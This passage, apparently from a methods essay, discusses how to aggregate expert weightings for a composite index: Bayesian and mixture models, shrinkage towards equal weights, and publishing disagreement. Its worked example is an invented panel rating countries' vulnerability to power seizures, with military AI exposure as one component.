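Mohammadi's earlier Bayesian best-worst method, developed with Rezaei, has the same structure. It treats the comparisons with the least important component as if they were points, and the comparisons with the most important component as points for the inverse of the weights. Only the upper line depends on the type of question, so a panel can mix methods, with some experts dividing points and others making comparisons.

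This model, with its single group average, does not capture the split in the invented panel. Under the model, the variance of a component's weight across experts is w(1 − w) / (γ + 1), where w is the average weight. The panel's weights on AI exposure have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.075, which implies a γ of about 2.2. With that γ, about one expert in five would give AI exposure a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, but nobody on the panel does.

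The Bayesian model also moves dissenters' estimated weights towards the group's. In one of Mohammadi's examples, six people compared five criteria. For one of them, the usual AHP calculation gives criterion C2 slightly more weight than C1 (0.320 against 0.302), but the Bayesian estimate gives C2 much less (0.260 against 0.411). The change may be right if the person was careless, but an index builder should not publish the Bayesian weights as that person's opinion.

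Mohammadi uses the model to calculate the confidence that one criterion is more important than another, or that one option ranks above another. In the same example, the confidence that C1 is more important than C2 is 1, although one of the six people considered C2 more important. The two are consistent because the figure describes the group average, not the share of people who agree. Readers of a published index could easily miss this difference. Suppose 100 experts split evenly between weights of 0.2 and 0.7 on AI exposure. Their mean is 0.45 with a standard error of 0.025, so a model could give about 98% confidence that the average expert weights put P above R, even though half the experts would disagree.

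The estimated precision can also be misleading, because the model treats 100 points as 100 separate pieces of evidence about what an expert thinks. Asking the same expert to divide 1,000 points would make the answer look much more precise.

Mohammadi's mixture model is more suitable for a divided panel. It allows several camps, each with its own average weights, and estimates the probability that each expert belongs to each camp. The builder has to choose the number of camps, and technical choices can affect which camp an expert is placed in. Mohammadi and colleagues sorted 148 airline passengers into three groups by what they wanted from baggage handling. Changing how the method measured the distance between two people's weights moved about 50 passengers to a different group. With a panel of 10 or 20, a builder can simply plot the weights and check whether experts with similar weights also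 give similar reasons.

### Shrinking the weights towards equality

If a panel is small, its average may be too noisy to take at face value, and the builder could move it partway towards equal weights. The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested something similar for regressions in a blog post on the argument for equal weights that Dawes made famous. Instead of forcing all the coefficients to be equal, a researcher would start by assuming that they are close to one another and let the data pull them apart. Gelman had not tried the idea. For a panel's weights, a simple version is

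final weight = 0.25 + k × (panel mean − 0.25)

where k is between 0 and 1. A standard choice is k = V / (V + E). V is how much the builder expects the true weights to vary around 0.25, expressed as a variance, and E is the squared standard error of the panel's mean.

For the five invented experts, E is 0.075 / 5, or 0.015. If the builder expects true weights to have a standard deviation of 0.1, V is 0.01 and k is 0.4. AI exposure then gets a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.4, and R leads P by 56 to 44.

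The result depends on what the builder counts as equal. If politics and AI each start with half the index, the same k gives AI exposure 0.46, and P leads by 54 to 46. Shrinkage also treats the gap between the two camps as noise, when it may be a real disagreement about how seizures work. Experts who divide points may already have started from equal shares and adjusted too little, and shrinking their answers would then make the bias worse. Shrinkage makes most sense when a few experts have hurriedly weighted a long list of similar indicators.

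### Disagreements that weights cannot express

All these methods assume that the experts agree on the formula and differ only over the numbers in it, but experts may disagree even about whether a component raises or lowers vulnerability.

One expert might argue that a president with obedient military AI is safer from rebellious colonels, so AI exposure protects the country. Another might reply that the same AI would help the president seize more power. Suppose the panel divides evenly, and the builder averages two versions of the index, one that counts a high AI score as dangerous and one that reverses the scale. A country's AI score x then becomes the average of x and 100 − x, which is always 50. AI exposure would no longer affect how countries compare on the index, even though every expert thought it mattered.

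Both experts could be right about whether AI exposure raises or lowers vulnerability, because they have different plotters in mind. The builder should publish one version of the index for seizures by the head of government and another for seizures by people outside the government, and choose the appropriate direction for AI exposure in each. If experts still disagree about the direction for the same kind of plotter, the builder needs a version for each view.

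Experts may also think that the effect of AI exposure depends on institutions. For instance, courts and legislatures that can block illegal orders might make even heavy military AI use fairly safe. A simple way to express this is to replace AI exposure in the formula with

institutional weakness × AI exposure / 100

With a weight of 0.4 on this product and 0.2 on each political component, P scores 21, Q 40, R 49 and S 63. An extra point of AI exposure now adds 0.28 to S's score, because its institutions are weak, but only 0.08 to P's. The weight that an expert with this view gives AI exposure will depend on which country the expert has in mind, and averaging that weight with other people's would hide the reason for it.

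Mohammadi suggests that a Bayesian model could handle interactions with a Choquet integral, a formula that gives a weight to each component and each combination of components. But with four components, a full version needs 14 numbers from each expert instead of three. It would be easier to ask the panel a few trade-off questions for both strong and weak institutions. If the answers differ greatly between the two cases, a separate version of the index that multiplies components could be published.

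### A format for publishing the results

A builder can publish the panel's disagreement in one table. In the example below, the five invented experts have exchanged reasons and answered a second time. Each expert still divides the remaining weight equally among the political components.

| Invented expert | AI exposure, before and after | Each political component, after | P | R | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
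| A | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.27 | 36.7 | 63.3 | Plots still need willing officers |
| B | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.27 | 36.7 | 63.3 | Courts can block military automation |
| C | 0.20, 0.35 | 0.22 | 46.7 | 53.3 | Had misread the question about ranges |
| D | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10 | 70 | 30 | AI can replace soldiers who refuse |
| E | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.13 | 63.3 | 36.7 | Agrees with D, but learned how courts delay plots |

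Readers can see from the reasons which changes came from learning and which from clearing up a misunderstanding. They can also see what evidence to look for. For instance, evidence that armies were replacing officers with AI would support D and E.

The mean weight on AI exposure is now 0.41, which puts P slightly ahead of R, by 50.7 to 49.3, although three of the five experts put R ahead. The builder should therefore print each camp's ranking next to the overall one:

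| Camp | Average weight on AI exposure | Order, most vulnerable first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.25 | S, R, Q, P |
| D and E | 0.65 | S, P, Q, R |

A note can then report how many experts support each comparison. All five put S above every other country, three put R above P, and two put P above R. These counts reflect experts' actual opinions, unlike the share of random weights that produce a given ranking.

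For a small panel, "two of five" is better than "40%", which readers could easily mistake for the probability that P is more vulnerable than R. The share depends on who is on the panel, so inviting two more AI researchers could turn the minority into a majority without any new evidence about power seizures.
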